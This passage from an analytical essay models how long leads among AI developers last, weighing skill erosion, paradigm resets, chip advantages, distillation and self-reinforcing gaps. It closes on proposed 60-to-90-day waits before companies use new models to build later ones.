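The table shows the results if each change adds 12 months. The half-life is the time the delay takes to halve, or 0.69 ÷ *δ*.

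| Half-life (months) | Months between changes | Delay just after a change | Delay just before the next | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 16 | 4 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 4.3 |

If the industry changes its methods twice as often, the average delay doubles unless the skill also spreads twice as fast. The real intervals have been irregular. The reasoning era began about 21 months after ChatGPT launched, and agentic training followed 8 to 14 months later, depending on the starting date chosen.

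Twelve months is probably too long for reasoning RL, since open models matched o1-preview's average score in 8.5 months, and that figure includes every cause of delay. If *S* were six months, all the delays in the table would be half as long.

The model also overstates the leads that companies gain right at a change, because a rival that can match a later advance can usually match an earlier one too. Allowing for this cuts the 12.8 months to about 12 when the half-life is six months, and to about nine when it is three.

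### What keeps a leader ahead

Under erosion, later changes add almost nothing to the delay, so it keeps shrinking. With a half-life of six months, a 12-month delay falls to three months after one year and to 0.75 months after two. A company that is still far ahead by then must owe its lead to something else, such as chips, money, secrets or data from its customers.

Chips are the obvious candidate for a lasting lead. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is its computing power, which is about nine times as great, while its lead in research is only a few months. An earlier estimate in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of total computing capacity at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, or about six to one.

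A lead in chips doesn't disappear when an engineer changes jobs or somebody publishes a recipe, and it may even grow. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a projection that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from both policies, argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. By comparison, skill alone produces an average delay of only 8.7 months, even with yearly resets and a half-life of six months, so a lasting lead of one to two years would have to come mostly from other things.

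Full resets can protect a leader indefinitely, but only if the same company pioneers every change. In the middle row of the table, the delay never falls below four months.

Under shrinking resets, the lead is longest just after a change and then soon disappears. Suppose three changes come two years apart and add 12, six and three months to a delay that halves every six months. The delay peaks at 12 months, then 6.8, then 3.4. It stays above three months for a year after the first change, seven months after the second and about five weeks after the third.

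If the changes come every year instead, the peaks are 12, 9 and 5.3 months, because less of the earlier delay has worn off. More frequent changes can therefore make a shrinking barrier look more stable than it is.

### If a rival makes the next change

In the model, whoever pioneers a paradigm change gains *S* months on everyone else. If changes come every year, a follower is four months behind just before a change, and pioneering that change puts it eight months ahead. If they come every two years, the follower is only 0.8 months behind, and pioneering the change puts it 11.2 months ahead. The old leader is easiest to overtake late in a cycle, when it has lost most of its skill advantage.

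Suppose there are two companies, and the first pioneers a share *p* of the changes. Its average lead over the long run is

average lead = (2*p* − 1) × *S* ÷ (*δ* × *τ*)

If the paradigm changes every year and the half-life is six months, a company that pioneers three out of four changes has an average lead of 4.3 months, half the lead it would have if it pioneered them all. If two companies each pioneer half the changes, the average lead is zero, although one company is usually ahead.

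Leadership has arguably passed between companies in this way once. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, but Cloutier and colleagues date the start of the agentic era to an Anthropic model. Both companies are American and had plenty of chips, so this doesn't show that a poorer follower could do the same.

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, gives a reason to think a Chinese company might find the next paradigm first. Only three American companies really compete at the frontier, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. They include unexpected ones such as the food-delivery company Meituan, which entered the field in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. If 20 such companies each had an independent 2 percent chance of finding the next paradigm first, there would be a 33 percent chance that at least one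 of them did. But having many companies helps less if they are all short of the same chips and trying similar ideas, as they may be.

If old skill carries over, the leader has less protection and a follower has less chance to overtake it. In the earlier formula, *S* is roughly (1 − *s*) × *h*, where *s* is the share of skill that carries over and *h* is the pioneer's head start in the new skill. If *h* is 12 months and half the skill carries over, *S* is six months. With yearly changes, the leader's average advantage then falls from 8.7 months to 4.3, and a follower that pioneers the next change gets four months ahead instead of eight.

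### Three routes for laboratories with less compute

Epoch AI considers three ways for a laboratory to compete with rivals that have ten times its computing power. It can find better methods faster than they do, replicate their methods, or learn from their models, mainly through distillation. Only the first can put it ahead. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory more than it helps those rivals.

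Finding better methods helps a laboratory most under full resets, because its rivals then need a long time to learn what it knows. Under erosion, richer laboratories soon adopt the discovery and apply it with more chips. Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories will innovate faster overall, although a shortage of chips pushes researchers to be efficient and a risky idea that fails wastes less when training runs are small. Checking whether a method works at scale takes a lot of computing power, and some methods help more as training runs grow. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

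Replicating the leaders' methods works well under erosion, and almost as well under shrinking resets once the first recipes appear. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that understood a new model instantly might need three months to train its own, while the leader keeps improving. If full resets come quickly, a follower that only replicates may master one method just as the leaders move on to another.

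Learning from rivals' models (distillation) is most valuable just after a reset, when a follower can gain access to a capability that its engineers don't yet know how to build. Distillation passes on little of the underlying skill, so the follower has to distill again after every reset. Under erosion, the follower's engineers already have the skill, and distillation mainly saves computing power.

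Epoch AI concludes that the three routes together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, though they might if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. That fits the model, in which a big *S* gives a follower its best chance of getting ahead. But the follower is less likely than a richer rival to make such a breakthrough, so resets are risky for it. Erosion reliably brings the follower close but doesn't put it ahead.

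### When a lead feeds itself

The model assumes that a delay always decays. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for RAND, examines when that assumption fails for two competing economies with very advanced AI. Once any initial advantages have faded, the gap in the quality of their technology changes at the rate

change in technology gap = λ × technology gap + β × deployment gap

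The deployment gap is the difference in how widely the two economies use AI. If λ is negative, the first term shrinks the technology gap as knowledge spreads. Sytsma's example, a λ of −0.14 a year, gives a half-life of about five years. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap widens without limit.

A gap can also widen even if each part of it would shrink on its own. Wide use of AI produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 14 percent a year if left alone. They will grow together if each adds more than 14 percent of its own size to the other every year. In that case, a leader that first got ahead through a brief skill barrier could stay ahead after the skill had spread.

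Sytsma's simulations produced both convergence and growing dominance across a wide range of assumptions. They assume that AI can replace human labor perfectly, so they illustrate possible mechanisms rather than forecast what will happen. An accompanying article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, notes that past leads such as Britain's monopoly on machinery eventually eroded. For AI companies, the most plausible feedback loop is using models to do AI research. If that accelerates a leader's progress, followers could fall further behind even if their skills improve every month.

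### Does a lead of a few months matter?

Even a short lead may matter a lot if it comes at a decisive moment. In *The free world must prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner writes that every month of lead will matter for safety. He worries that democracies and authoritarian states in a tight race would abandon caution because each feared the other would get superintelligence first.

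Each month of a lead may also become more valuable. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead covers as much progress as six months used to. But METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a more extreme case, in which AI rapidly improves the software behind AI. It gives about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would compress at least three years of progress into a year or less, and about a 40 percent chance that it would do so in four months or less. If three years of progress took four months, a two-month lead would equal about 18 months of progress at the old rate.

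Computer security provides a real example. Anthropic gave selected partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the Firefox browser's developers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Defenders who get such a model a few months before attackers do can fix flaws the attackers would otherwise find. If attackers had gotten it first, the same few months would have helped them.

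One reply is that followers don't need the best model, only one good enough for their purpose. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), compares frontier models to ever-faster cars. A racing driver cares about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour, but most people don't. Anthropic considers model capability the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit in capability by adopting nearly-as-good AI faster. Once a follower's model can do something dangerous, the leader's newer model doesn't take that ability away, so a lead only gives others time to prepare.

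This reply is convincing for ordinary work, where a model's value depends on the job. It is weaker where two sides work against each other, because what counts as good enough depends on the opponent. Furman himself makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where he says the second-best model may not work.

Luck partly determines how high the skill barrier is when the decisive capability arrives. In the first row of the table, the lead from an advance made at a random time has a roughly even chance of lasting more than three months. The lead lasts about a year if the decisive capability arrives with a change of paradigm, but a few weeks if it arrives just before the next change.

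### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed deliberately giving up some time. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines American legislation that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

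The proposed wait of two to three months is a large part of some of the delays in the model. In the first and third rows of the table, the delay is below three months for almost half of each cycle. With no further changes, a delay that began at 12 months falls to three within a year. With yearly resets and a half-life of six months, the delay is always longer than the proposed wait.

But a 90-day wait can shorten a lead by more or less than 90 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model from the same organization, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay a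 later milestone, superintelligence, by 126 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay exceeds 60 days because each new model has to wait, but isn't larger because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker.

If only American companies waited, a delay of two to five months would use up much of their lead over China. In October, Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put that lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The loss could be smaller, because followers that learn from American models would probably slow down too. It could be larger if directing AI researchers turns out to be the next scarce skill, since American companies would get less practice with the newest models.

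If all American companies waited, their relative positions would stay much the same, but waiting alone is riskier. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because leading American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart." Yet Lifland's modeling suggests that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Both claims can be true because a company that trains a model late can lose sales and prestige, but it loses little skill, since its researchers keep experimenting in the meantime.

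The proposed wait is short compared with the time Amodei thinks would be useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't gain that much time. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

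A lead in skill couldn't offset a unilateral slowdown of that length under any of the three patterns, except perhaps for a year just after a large reset. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls.

Parrack makes the fullest case that the United States has time to slow down, based on its advantage in chips. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. An American laboratory that had used up its whole lead could then gain almost a month on its rival every month. Parrack adds that rushing also causes delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a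 canceled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

The main danger to this plan is theft. Parrack warns that China could take over much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a finished model's parameters. The skill barrier would offer little protection, because running a stolen model takes far less skill than training one.
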